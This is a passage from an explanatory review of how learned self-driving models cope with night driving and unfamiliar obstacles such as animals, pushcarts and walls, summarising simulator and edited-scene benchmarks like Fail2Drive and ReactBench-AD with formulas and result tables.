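NightSteps has no daytime clips for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to darkness. The clips also leave out the hardest cases, because Takken and You kept footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible and used an object detector to find and mark them. A pedestrian the detector missed in the dark could not become a test case. NightSteps does not test braking, because neither AI model controlled a vehicle.

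*AVOID* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers both darkness and unseen objects. Its images show obstacles such as a suitcase, a nightstand and a black cow on the roads of CARLA, a driving simulator, under 42 combinations of weather and time of day. The training and validation images contain 39 kinds of obstacle, and the test images contain six others, in towns the models had not seen either.

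The main task is to label every pixel that belongs to an obstacle. The score is the overlap between the labelled area and the true one, divided by their combined area. One of the better networks, BiSeNet, fell from 65% on the validation images to 51% on the test images, and another, ESANet, from 88% to 49%. New obstacles and new towns both contribute to these drops. The main results are averages over all 42 conditions, so they cannot show whether an unseen obstacle is harder to find at night than at noon.

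AVOID also includes a driving test, on which the best model scored 97.1 out of 100, close to the 97.9 scored by the program that had demonstrated the driving. But a model could do very well on this test without having learned an emergency stop, because the correct response was to steer around the obstacle. When Jeong and colleagues recorded the demonstrations, they alerted the vehicle to each obstacle at a distance of 10 m, then had it follow a path around the obstacle. They also limited the number of pedestrians and other vehicles so that the demonstrating vehicle would not stop abruptly for them.

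*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, scores complete driving plans by day and at night, but only in an open-loop test. From day to night, the average path error of the driving model VAD rose by about half, from 0.62 m to 0.94 m, while the share of its plans that led to a collision rose by about a sixth, from 1.87% to 2.16%. Path error alone would therefore be a poor guide to the added danger. The comparison does not test transfer, because the training and test data came from the same domain.

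### When the headlights reveal the pedestrian too late

A model can also fail at night because of how the program it imitated drove. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a failure in TransFuser++, a driving model that learned in the CARLA simulator by imitating a rule-based program called the "expert". The expert reads the position of every road user directly from the simulator, so it registers a pedestrian in the dark long before any camera could show one.

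In the night-time example, the car turns while a pedestrian is on the road. The expert would brake while the pedestrian is still hidden, so a recording of its driving would pair braking with an image of an apparently empty road. TransFuser++ receives no visible cue to brake, so it drives on. The headlights light up the pedestrian only a couple of frames before the collision.

By this point the expert would already have slowed down, so its recordings would contain no case of a car still moving this fast so close to a newly visible pedestrian. TransFuser++ has driven itself into a state outside its training distribution, and it never learned to brake from there. Researchers call this covariate shift. It can happen even if the model recognises the pedestrian once the light falls on them.

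Zimmerlin and colleagues call this explanation likely but do not test it at night. Their indirect evidence comes from pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The original expert slowed down for these pedestrians before they were clearly visible. When the researchers adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 m from a pedestrian in plain view, models that learned from it hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change. Models apparently learn much more easily from an expert that reacts to what they can see.

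TransFuser++ also had a lidar, a laser scanner that emits its own light, so darkness alone should not have hidden the pedestrian from all of its sensors. In another failure, the model did not return to its lane after traffic cones had left the camera image, although the lidar still registered them. Zimmerlin and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the camera in that case. The same reliance may have contributed to the night-time collision.

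In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the expert around what the model can observe. The new expert ignores road users outside the camera's view and accounts for weather and time of day when deciding what is visible. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even without a predicted collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. With the same model and amount of data, the average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a set of long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short routes. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or other offence.

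The researchers made all these changes together and do not report night driving separately, so the gain from the night-time adjustments is unknown. This problem should be smaller in recordings of human drivers, because people cannot brake for a pedestrian they cannot see, but it could still arise wherever the driver sees better than the camera.

### Brighter images, synthetic nights and other sensors

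Developers can convert a model's night images into something closer to day instead of training the model to handle darkness. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained several such conversion methods on their aligned pairs and used others ready-made, then measured how well the detectors found cars in the converted images.

| Night images given to the detector | General detector | Detector fine-tuned by day |
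|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| Converted by SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |
| Converted by Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Converted by LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Converted by EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |

SNR-Aware more than tripled the score of the detector fine-tuned on daytime images. But the researchers split the images from each drive at random between training and testing, so many test images probably have near-identical neighbours in the training set. The result is likely to be much weaker on unfamiliar roads. The other methods in the table all made the general detector worse.

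A convincing daytime picture can also be wrong. ControlNet, which adapts an image generator to the task, scored best on most measures of how good an image looks by itself. It did much worse than SNR-Aware when the researchers compared its output with the real daytime image, and it sometimes invented details. An emergency braking system using such images could brake for an invented obstacle or fail to brake for a pedestrian who had been smoothed out of the picture, which could be fatal.

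Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried the conversion on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded on ordinary roads. The detectors had trained only on its daytime images, so this tests how well they transfer to night. A camera-only detector scored 0.134 on the night images. SNR-Aware raised this to 0.148, and a method developed on nuScenes raised it to 0.176. A detector that combined cameras with radar scored 0.435 without conversion and up to 0.485 with it.

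The two detectors differ in more than the radar, so the radar may not explain all of the difference in their performance. The researchers also converted only the front camera's images and left the other five views dark. Even so, the difference between the detectors is several times larger than any improvement from the conversion.

Another approach is to generate night images and train on them. *Drive&Gen* fine-tuned a planner on a mixture of real and generated video, then tested it on real driving. In rain, the mixture clearly beat real video alone. The paper is more cautious about night driving, because traffic density affects the results along with the light. The approach also depends on how accurately the generator renders dark roads. If it makes pedestrians slightly too visible, the planner will be trained for better visibility than real headlights provide.

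Lidar and radar don't need daylight, so they can supply information that cameras miss in the dark. Nguyen and colleagues compared several sensor combinations on the long simulated routes, using TransFuser v6, the successor to TransFuser++. One camera-only version scored 43. Adding either lidar or radar raised the score to 52, and adding both raised it to 54. These scores are averages over all lighting conditions, so the benefit at night could be larger or smaller.

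Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series, Volume III* (2005), 30 people drove on a test road on clear nights with 12 configurations of headlights and night-vision equipment. Thermal imaging let drivers detect pedestrians and cyclists in dark clothing from significantly further away than ordinary dipped halogen headlights did. The other alternatives did about as well as the halogen headlights. Thermal imaging should also help with detecting a goat, but a pushcart at the same temperature as the road could remain hard to see.

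Some of the evidence for night-time ability is little more than pictures. *Metis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a world-action model for cars and for robots that travel through cities. The researchers tested it on a four-legged robot, without further training for the task, by having the robot avoid obstacles indoors by day and outdoors at night. The paper shows four examples in which the robot planned a suitable path, but doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate. The setting changed along with the light, so even full results would not isolate the effect of darkness. A small robot can also stop almost on the spot, unlike a car.

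## Recognising obstacles absent from training

A driving system that has no class for pushcarts may hit one even at noon, when the camera records it clearly. To register the cart, the system can assign it to the most similar class it was trained on, detect that something occupies the road, flag part of the scene as unusual, or use features that a network learned from captioned pictures. Each approach fails in different circumstances.

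### Datasets with carts and animals

Which objects are unseen depends on where the training data come from. *IDD-3D* (2022), a dataset of Indian traffic, includes hand carts, auto-rickshaws and animals on the road. Its predecessor, *IDD* (2018), notes that even common road users vary widely in appearance there, so an Indian truck may also look unlike the trucks in European training data.

*CODA* (2022) takes its rare objects from three existing driving datasets, recorded mostly in well-regulated urban areas. An object qualified if it blocked the car's path or was about to, and was either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one.

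*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) uses camera and lidar recordings of real roads in sun, rain, snow and darkness. Its unknown objects include shopping carts and waste-collection carts. The researchers placed some objects on or beside the road and came across others by chance. Whether an object counts as an unknown obstacle depends on its location as well as its type, so a bin at the edge of the road counts as one, while a bin on the far side of the pavement counts as background.

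Developers can also train on such data. A model trained on labelled hand carts has a class for them, so anyone testing transfer has to keep hand carts out of the training set.

### Assigning the nearest known class

A typical classifier calculates a score z for each of its K classes and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, even for an object that fits no class. Suppose a pushcart scores 2 for bicycle, 1 for person and 0 for car. The classifier then gives 67% to bicycle, 24% to person and 9% to car. If all three scores were five points lower because the cart resembled none of these classes, the probabilities would be the same.

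A car may brake in time for a cart it has mislabelled as a bicycle, because the cart still has a bounding box, a distance and a closing speed. But the label brings assumptions about size and motion. If the system assumes that bicycles keep moving, it may predict that a stationary cart will clear the lane. Detectors usually also have a background category, and a cart assigned to it gets no bounding box.

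### Volvo and the kangaroos

Assumptions about one kind of animal can fail for another. In an early case, Volvo Cars sent a team to a nature reserve near Canberra in 2015 to film kangaroos for a new detection system. The company had already studied moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden, and described kangaroos as smaller and more erratic. Its system used radar to find moving objects and a camera to determine their direction.

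After 18 months, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and then closer when it landed. Just Auto's *Saving Skippy* says this happened because the system used the road surface as a reference point, which had worked in Sweden.

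The geometry is simple if a camera judges distance by where an object appears to touch a flat road. For a camera at height h and an animal at distance D with its feet at height k above the road,

estimated distance = D × h ÷ (h − k)

With the camera at 1.3 m, a kangaroo 30 m away appears to be 49 m away when it is 0.5 m off the ground, and 30 m away again when it lands. Changes this large in the estimated distance make Hiratsuka and colleagues' rule restart its measurements, so a hopping kangaroo could keep resetting it even if the detector had a kangaroo class. Volvo's software may have worked differently, and the company's public statements include no detection rates.

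### Detecting occupied space

A system can avoid having to name the cart by checking only whether something solid is in the way. Lidar suits this well because it measures the positions of surfaces directly. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes how CODA's developers used lidar to find some of the dataset's rare objects. They grouped lidar points into clusters, located each cluster in the camera image, and kept those that an object detector could not classify.

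The approach needs enough points on the object. For an object of width w and height h at distance D, a lidar whose beams are an angle θ apart in both directions returns about

number of points = w × h ÷ (D × θ)²

with θ in radians. If the beams are 0.35° apart, a solid cart 1 m wide and 1 m high returns about 43 points at 25 m, 11 at 50 m and 4 at 80 m. Autoware's braking module requires ten points by default, so it could register the cart from about 52 m. A car at 80 km/h needs 42 m to stop, which leaves less than half a second to spare. A cart made of open bars that let half the beams through would qualify only from about 37 m, which is too late.

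Detecting that a space is occupied also does not identify the object. An empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size produce similar clusters, but only the block justifies an emergency stop in fast traffic. A cluster also does not show that someone behind the cart is about to push it into the lane.

Systems without lidar or radar must infer occupied space from images, usually with a network trained on recorded scenes. Such a network may fail on objects absent from those scenes.

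### Flagging anomalies

An anomaly detector marks whatever does not look like the training data. In the strict form of the task in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark of real road images, any previously unseen object counts as an anomaly. One simple method uses the classifier's own doubt:

anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

The pushcart that the classifier labelled a bicycle with 67% confidence would score 0.33. This method works only if the classifier's confidence is lower for unknown objects than for known ones, which is often not the case.

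Yan and colleagues tested this simple score and several others on lidar points, using networks trained without any of the unknown objects. They report how often a randomly chosen unknown point scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would give 50%. With a network called P3Former, the simple score gave 26%, so the network was usually more confident about the unknown objects than about the known ones. A different score, which flags points that the network doesn't match to any known class, gave 90% with P3Former but only 51% with another network.

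The best method, LIDO, achieved 92%, but when the researchers set it to catch 95% of the unknown points, it also flagged 33% of the known ones. Unknown objects make up a tiny share of each scene, so false flags greatly outnumber correct ones. When the researchers chose the threshold in advance on separate recordings, LIDO's overlap score for unknown objects was 1.07%, meaning it wrongly flagged or missed about 92 points for every one it flagged correctly.

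Braking hard whenever this detector flags a few points in the lane would cause constant false braking. A car could ignore flags outside its path and require flags in several consecutive frames before braking, but Yan and colleagues scored each frame separately, so their results don't include any improvement from these steps.

Adding a camera did not reliably help. It raised one network's average overlap score for known classes from 35% to 48% in familiar scenes but lowered it from 31% to 28% in scenes with unknown objects. It also made that network worse at separating known from unknown points, whichever of the five scores was used to separate them. Only four of the 33 sequences with unknown objects were recorded at night, and the main results combine all conditions.

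In *Strategies Towards Reliable Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving*, Gasperini (2024) presents a method that outlines unseen objects as well as known ones. He notes that most research still focuses on daytime scenes with good visibility and known objects.

### Features from captioned pictures

Networks trained on images with captions can recognise far more kinds of object than a driving dataset labels. In a common design, one network turns an image into a list of numbers v and another turns a caption into a list t of the same length. Training increases the similarity of matching pairs and reduces that of mismatched ones:

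similarity = (v · t) ÷ (|v| × |t|)

A developer can then compare part of a camera image with the phrase "a pushcart" without labelling any pushcarts beforehand. CODA's developers used such a network, FILIP, to suggest labels for a later version of CODA, and people then checked the labels.

This method still requires someone to think of the word "pushcart", and a distant cart may cover too few pixels for a good match. A vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't need to be given the word, but it may represent the cart internally without this affecting the driving plan.

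Having a VLA describe the scene in words before it acts does not solve this. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the VLA SimLingo repeatedly on 220 simulated routes, with and without generated text. The text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

### Fail2Drive's paired routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the most direct test of whether driving models cope with unfamiliar obstacles. It uses 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator, averaging 219 m. One route in each pair uses situations that CARLA already provides. The other keeps the same road, starting points and traffic but introduces a specific change, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes, which models may not train on, although they may be pretrained on other data.

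A route counts as a success only if the car finishes in time without a single infraction. The researchers combine this success rate with the average driving score, which falls with each infraction:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

They ran seven learned models three times each, along with a rule-based expert that they had extended to handle the new scenarios.

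| Model | Input | Success rate, familiar → changed | Relative fall | Combined score, familiar → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% → 31.4% | 19.7% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% → 27.6% | 24.0% | 41.2 → 33.9 |
| Orion (VLA) | Six cameras | 52.0% → 46.0% | 11.5% | 52.5 → 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% → 56.7% | 19.8% | 72.4 → 61.5 |
| SimLingo (VLA) | One camera | 79.3% → 55.0% | 30.6% | 80.9 → 62.2 |
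| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% → 61.1% | 22.2% | 80.8 → 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% → 58.0% | 31.8% | 86.4 → 64.8 |
| Rule-based expert | True state of the simulation | 97.0% → 95.3% | 1.8% | 96.3 → 94.6 |

On average, the learned models' success rate fell by 15 percentage points, a relative fall of 22.8%, and their combined score fell by 16.3% in relative terms.

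Pretraining on images and text did not prevent the drop. Of the six models that drive from sensor data, SimLingo had the largest relative fall in success rate and Orion the smallest. But Orion already failed almost half of the familiar routes, so it had fewer successes to lose. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore based their closer analysis on the four models with combined scores above 70 on familiar routes.

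The next table gives these models' combined scores on the changed routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

| What the model must do | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Steer around an obstacle | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
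| Behave in an unfamiliar way | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |
| Ignore something harmless | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |

The models were much better at slowing for unfamiliar obstacles than at steering around them. They were worst at behaviour that CARLA's standard scenarios rarely demonstrate, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane.

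The averages are not fully comparable, however. In one pair of routes, an animal replaces a pedestrian, so both routes contain a hazard. In others, a blocked road or pedestrians walking in the lane replace an empty road, so only one of the two routes has a hazard. The 53.6% fall therefore reflects both the difficulty of handling any hazard and the hazard's unfamiliarity.

### Slowing for animals

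The small fall of 7.2% suggests that slowing down transfers fairly well between objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues call this a promising sign. A model may have learned from pedestrians and cars to brake for most things that enter its lane, and the required action is the same whether a person or a deer is crossing.

Differences between the animals suggest a less encouraging explanation, that the models rely on nearest-class detection. They assign an animal to the most similar class they know, which works only if the animal resembles a pedestrian. The detectors in TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to trigger the correct response to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD tended to label an animal as a pedestrian and place the bounding box around its legs.

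A car may also brake for a pushcart by chance, because its detector recognises the legs of the person pushing it, although the front of the cart could be a metre or two closer to the car. If the cart is standing alone in the lane, the detector has no legs to recognise and the car may not brake.

The evidence does not show which explanation matters more. Gerstenecker and colleagues give no success rates for individual animals, and the 7.2% also covers four other scenario classes: defaced stop signs, braking cars without working brake lights, ordinary cars that take priority as emergency vehicles do, and pedestrians who emerge from behind unfamiliar objects. In several of these, the car must stop for something quite ordinary. Some failures are also minor. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of cases because it stopped too far from the line rather than driving through.

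A better test would use a deer, a pig and a rolling barrel, each crossing the same road at the same speed. If the model braked for all three, resemblance to a pedestrian could not explain the braking.

### Obstacles plainly visible in lidar

The models did very badly when they had to steer around unfamiliar objects blocking part of the lane. Combined scores were 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT 2.0, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. In one TransFuser++ example, the obstacle is clearly visible in the lidar data, but the model draws no bounding box around it and fails to avoid it.

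Lidar supplies the points, but a network must still learn how to respond to them. In CARLA's standard scenarios, the obstacles a car has to steer around are mostly cones, warning signs and a small set of vehicles. A model could learn to avoid anything in its lane, or only to change lanes when it detects a warning sign. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so training does little to favour the more general one.

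Tests on altered construction sites show that the models relied on such cues. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56. SimLingo has no lidar, and the researchers conclude that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the lidar pattern of the standard construction site. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead. Its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed them and left only the large warning sign.

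PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it cannot miss an obstacle because of poor light or a strange appearance. Its failures must therefore arise in how it plans from those positions. At fully blocked roads, its combined score fell by 69.5%, the most of any model. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the sizes and locations of objects in training. The model also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would stand at a CARLA construction site.

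The most extreme scenario puts a wall across the road. All four models' combined scores fell from about 100 to 0. Most of the walls carry a life-size photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. But the picture cannot explain the failure of PlanT 2.0, which receives no images, and lidar measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it. The models must also have failed at the plain brick wall, since a combined score of 0 requires a success rate of 0.

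The expert's success rate of 95.3% shows that the changed routes are solvable. It does not show that hand-written rules generalise better, because the expert's developers adapted it to these scenarios. Autoware's module is a better comparison, because its rule makes the car brake for any sufficiently large cluster of points in its path. TransFuser++ has no such rule, so whether it brakes for an obstacle depends on what it has learned.

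Average driving scores can hide whether a model has learned when to pass an obstacle and when to stop. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tests driving models in CARLA on obstacles that leave either enough room to pass or too little. Its decision accuracy averages how often a model passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there isn't. A car that always stopped would score 0.50. BridgeDrive, a recent model with the fourth-highest driving score in the comparison, had a decision accuracy of 0.26. TransFuser++ scored 0.49, and even the rule-based expert scored only 0.74.

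### What the simulation leaves open

Gerstenecker and colleagues concede that CARLA is only partly realistic and that their results may not transfer to real roads. They limit their claims to controlled comparisons in simulation, and argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. They also acknowledge that no testing can cover every rare event.

Success in CARLA may not even be necessary for recognising unfamiliar obstacles on real roads, since a model trained on real recordings could fail in CARLA simply because the images look artificial. CARLA's small stock of objects also makes it unusually easy for a model trained there to do well with shortcuts instead of a general rule. Recorded traffic contains many more kinds of obstacle, so training on it would favour a general rule more, though it would also provide fewer examples of each obstacle.

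Fail2Drive has 100 pairs across 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, so its results for single scenarios are rough. None of the classes changes the lighting, so Fail2Drive has no result for an animal at night.

### Newer models and added safety checks

Newer models do better on Fail2Drive, but their results still drop substantially on the changed routes. In Ling and colleagues' comparison, BridgeDrive succeeded on 95% of familiar routes and 75% of changed ones, a relative fall of 21%. TransFuser v6 fell from 93% to 71%. Across the five newer models, the relative fall ranged from 17% to 30%.

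Training on a model's own near-failures seems to help. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses examples from the moments before an expert would have had to take over. The resulting model's success rate on the changed routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. The model also slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, although its training contained no such scenario.

Other developers leave the driving model as it is and add checks around it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares camera and lidar data to find missed objects, and a rule rejects any plan that would hit one. If no plan passes, a language model picks a manoeuvre such as braking or reversing, and the rule checks that too. The system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on Fail2Drive. But its developers had trained extra modules for these tests to detect pedestrians and static obstacles, so the result does not show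 that an unchanged detector would recognise an animal such as a pig. In some cases, the car avoided a collision but got stuck because the system found no acceptable way forward.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *ROSE-Drive*. Their program plans a path around an obstacle from its measured size and the free space beside it, so the same code can handle a parked van and a pushcart. It raised BridgeDrive's success rate on the changed routes from 75% to 94%. However, they revised this version using its runs on Fail2Drive, so the 94% does not measure transfer to unseen scenarios.

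## Why a model may recognise a hazard and still not brake

In the Fail2Drive tests, PlanT 2.0 received the true position of every object and still failed to avoid many of them. A model that drives from camera images could fail in the same way, recognising an obstacle but still planning a path through it. Failing to recognise the obstacle could also lead to a collision, so a collision alone is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

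Researchers use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one scene that differ only in whether the hazard is there. Any difference between a model's two plans therefore comes from the hazard. If the plans hardly differ, researchers can look for separate evidence that the model recognised the hazard.

### How ReactBench-AD works

Theodoridis and colleagues built ReactBench-AD from real camera recordings. It has 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, and 1,045 from PhysicalAI-AV, an Nvidia dataset. They made three versions of each scene, each with a different computer-generated obstacle: a pedestrian crossing the road, a pedestrian standing in the lane or a stationary car.

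The object is placed where the recording car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 s later, so the car hits it after this "look-ahead time" if it drives on as recorded. The crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and reaches that point at the same moment as the car. The software draws the object into the camera views and past frames, with the correct size and perspective, and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

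At a steady speed v and look-ahead time τ, a stationary object is v × τ ahead. To stop in that distance, the car needs a deceleration of

a = v² ÷ (2 × v × τ) = v ÷ (2τ)

The cars in ReactBench-AD drive at 5 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, stopping with a look-ahead time of 0.5 s requires braking at 11.1 m/s², which is more than a car can manage, and 1 s requires 5.6 m/s². But 2 s requires only 2.8 m/s², slightly less than the gentle braking that Autoware's module assumes. A model that fails at 2 s has failed to plan fairly ordinary braking, so a lack of practice in emergency stops does not fully explain the failure.

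A plan counts as safe if the car causes no collision in the first four seconds. In the NAVSIM scenes it must also stay on the drivable area, which PhysicalAI-AV has no maps to check. P is the percentage of plans that are safe, and the edit effect is

ΔP = P(plan made with the object visible) − P(plan made without it)

Theodoridis and colleagues score both plans in the edited scene, with the object present. The second term is therefore the score the model would have received if it had ignored the object. It can be above zero, because a car that was going to turn or slow down anyway may not hit the object. Both plans start from the same random seed, so chance variation in the model's output does not affect ΔP.

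### Weak reactions in six models

Four of the six models are vision-language-action models (AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2), and two are world-action models (DriveWAM and SimWAM). The table gives ΔP in percentage points at a look-ahead time of 2 s, the easiest setting.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
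| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | PhysicalAI-AV | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Four of the six models gained less than 6 points, whatever the object or look-ahead time. The two built on video generators did about as badly as AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, so learning to predict video did not noticeably help. In the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, the share of safe plans rose from 2% to only 38%. At 0.5 s, every model gained less than one point. Some of those collisions were unavoidable, but excluding them changes ΔP by at most 0.2 points.

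The PhysicalAI-AV results are a fairer test of the Alpamayo models than the NAVSIM results. On NAVSIM, the models had fewer cameras than in training, and their frames were 0.5 s apart instead of 0.1 s.

A model could brake too weakly to avoid a collision but still make it less severe. Where both plans led to a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 reduced the speed at contact by up to 10 km/h. For the four weakest models, the average reduction was always less than 2 km/h. In 35% of AutoVLA's pairs with a crossing pedestrian, the two plans differed by less than 5 cm on average.

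ReactBench-AD is an open-loop test and does not capture late reactions, so these percentages are not collision rates. This limitation matters most at long look-ahead times, when the model has more time to make another plan.

### Other edited scenes

Two other studies, which edited scenes in different ways, found similarly weak reactions. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to add hazards to scenes from nuScenes, producing 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. The hazards fall into 21 types, including collapsed road surfaces and previously hidden pedestrians who come into view. All seven models tested planned a path into the hazard's area in more than 78% of cases.

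Changing a plan more did not necessarily make it safer. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by an average of 2.20 m, but still entered the hazard's area in 78.9% of cases. ST-P3, a 2022 model without a language model, changed its plans by 1.57 m and entered the area least often, in 78.1% of cases.

ExceptionDrive covers more kinds of hazard than ReactBench-AD but measures them less exactly. A network estimates each hazard's position from the edited images, and the editing process has no separate step to keep the geometry consistent across camera views. The unsafe rate also covers only plans made with the hazard visible, so it does not measure how many collisions the models' reactions prevented.

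In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed real pedestrians from images instead of inserting pedestrians, which models might ignore because they look artificial. The main test used six driving models and 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. Since the recording car was usually stationary, the researchers also ran each scene with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s.

In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of the pedestrian's later path, so a reaction was necessary. A reaction counted as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence changed the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the clearance by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 cases (1.9%) met both conditions.

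The first condition is easy to meet. Over a plan of length T, a steady deceleration a shifts the car's position by an average of

average shift = a × T² ÷ 6

The plans last 2.5 s, so a deceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would be enough. Most models therefore did not even plan to slow gently. The altered speeds may have contributed, because AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 receive several past frames, and frames from a stationary car contradict an input speed of 8 m/s.

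Yang and colleagues also show why a low collision rate can be misleading. In a related test on nuScenes images, DiffusionDrive planned to travel only half as far as the human driver. Its plans rarely reached the pedestrian because they were so short, which had little to do with recognising the pedestrian. Any change that made its plans longer could therefore lead to more collisions.

### Darkness in the edited scenes

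Yang and colleagues also darkened the images, reduced their colour and added noise and a blue tint. An independent detector still found 90% of the pedestrians. On the nuScenes images, removing the pedestrian moved every model's plan only 23% to 47% as much as these alterations did.

Three of the models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in the darkened images and passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only model with lidar, slowed by 8%, as a driver might reasonably do at night, and kept further away. Lidar may explain the difference, but one model is too few to be sure.

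A darkened daytime image lacks the headlight beams and glare of a real night. The result is therefore better evidence that unfamiliar images can disturb these models' choice of speed than that the models drive faster after dark.

ReactBench-AD includes some real night scenes, but Theodoridis and colleagues do not report results by lighting. The inserted objects are also lit unrealistically for night driving, because the software takes the colour of the light from the sky and its strength from the typical brightness of the image, and does not model headlights. Stationary objects are at most about 22 m away, the distance a car covers in 2 s at 40 km/h. Dipped headlights would usually reach that far, so many of the inserted objects are probably too dim. A weak reaction in those scenes could come from poor rendering instead of the model generalising poorly to darkness.

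### Evidence that models recognise the hazard

Theodoridis and colleagues ran a standard object detector on the edited images to check that the inserted objects were recognisable, and it found 99.3% of them. The objects therefore look enough like people and cars for a network trained on real photographs to recognise them, but this does not show that the driving models recognised them.

The researchers also tested ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM on real stationary cars. They chose 308 scenes in which the recording car was almost at a standstill, 5 to 15 m behind a stationary vehicle. They kept the images and changed only the speed and past motion in the input, so that the car appeared to be approaching the vehicle. These models receive a single image, so the visual input cannot conflict with the altered speed.

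| Model | Safe plans at 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 5.9% |
| DriveWAM | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 28.9% | 7.4% |
| SimWAM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.4% | 5.8% |

At 1.5 s, the models still almost never planned a stop, although a deceleration of at most 3 m/s² would have been enough. Artificial-looking objects therefore cannot be the main reason for their failures. However, a single image does not show whether a car is moving, so the models may have recognised the car and expected it to drive on.

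The Alpamayo models provide more direct evidence, because they generate a sentence of reasoning before each plan. When a pedestrian was inserted, the sentence mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping in the vast majority of scenes, but most of the plans still led to a collision.

The two models also braked by different amounts, although they recognised the standing pedestrian about equally often. Alpamayo 1.5 described the pedestrian as standing in the lane in 60% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56%. By the end of the four seconds, the pedestrian's presence had slowed Alpamayo 1.5 by an average of 13.0 km/h and Alpamayo 2 by 7.7 km/h.

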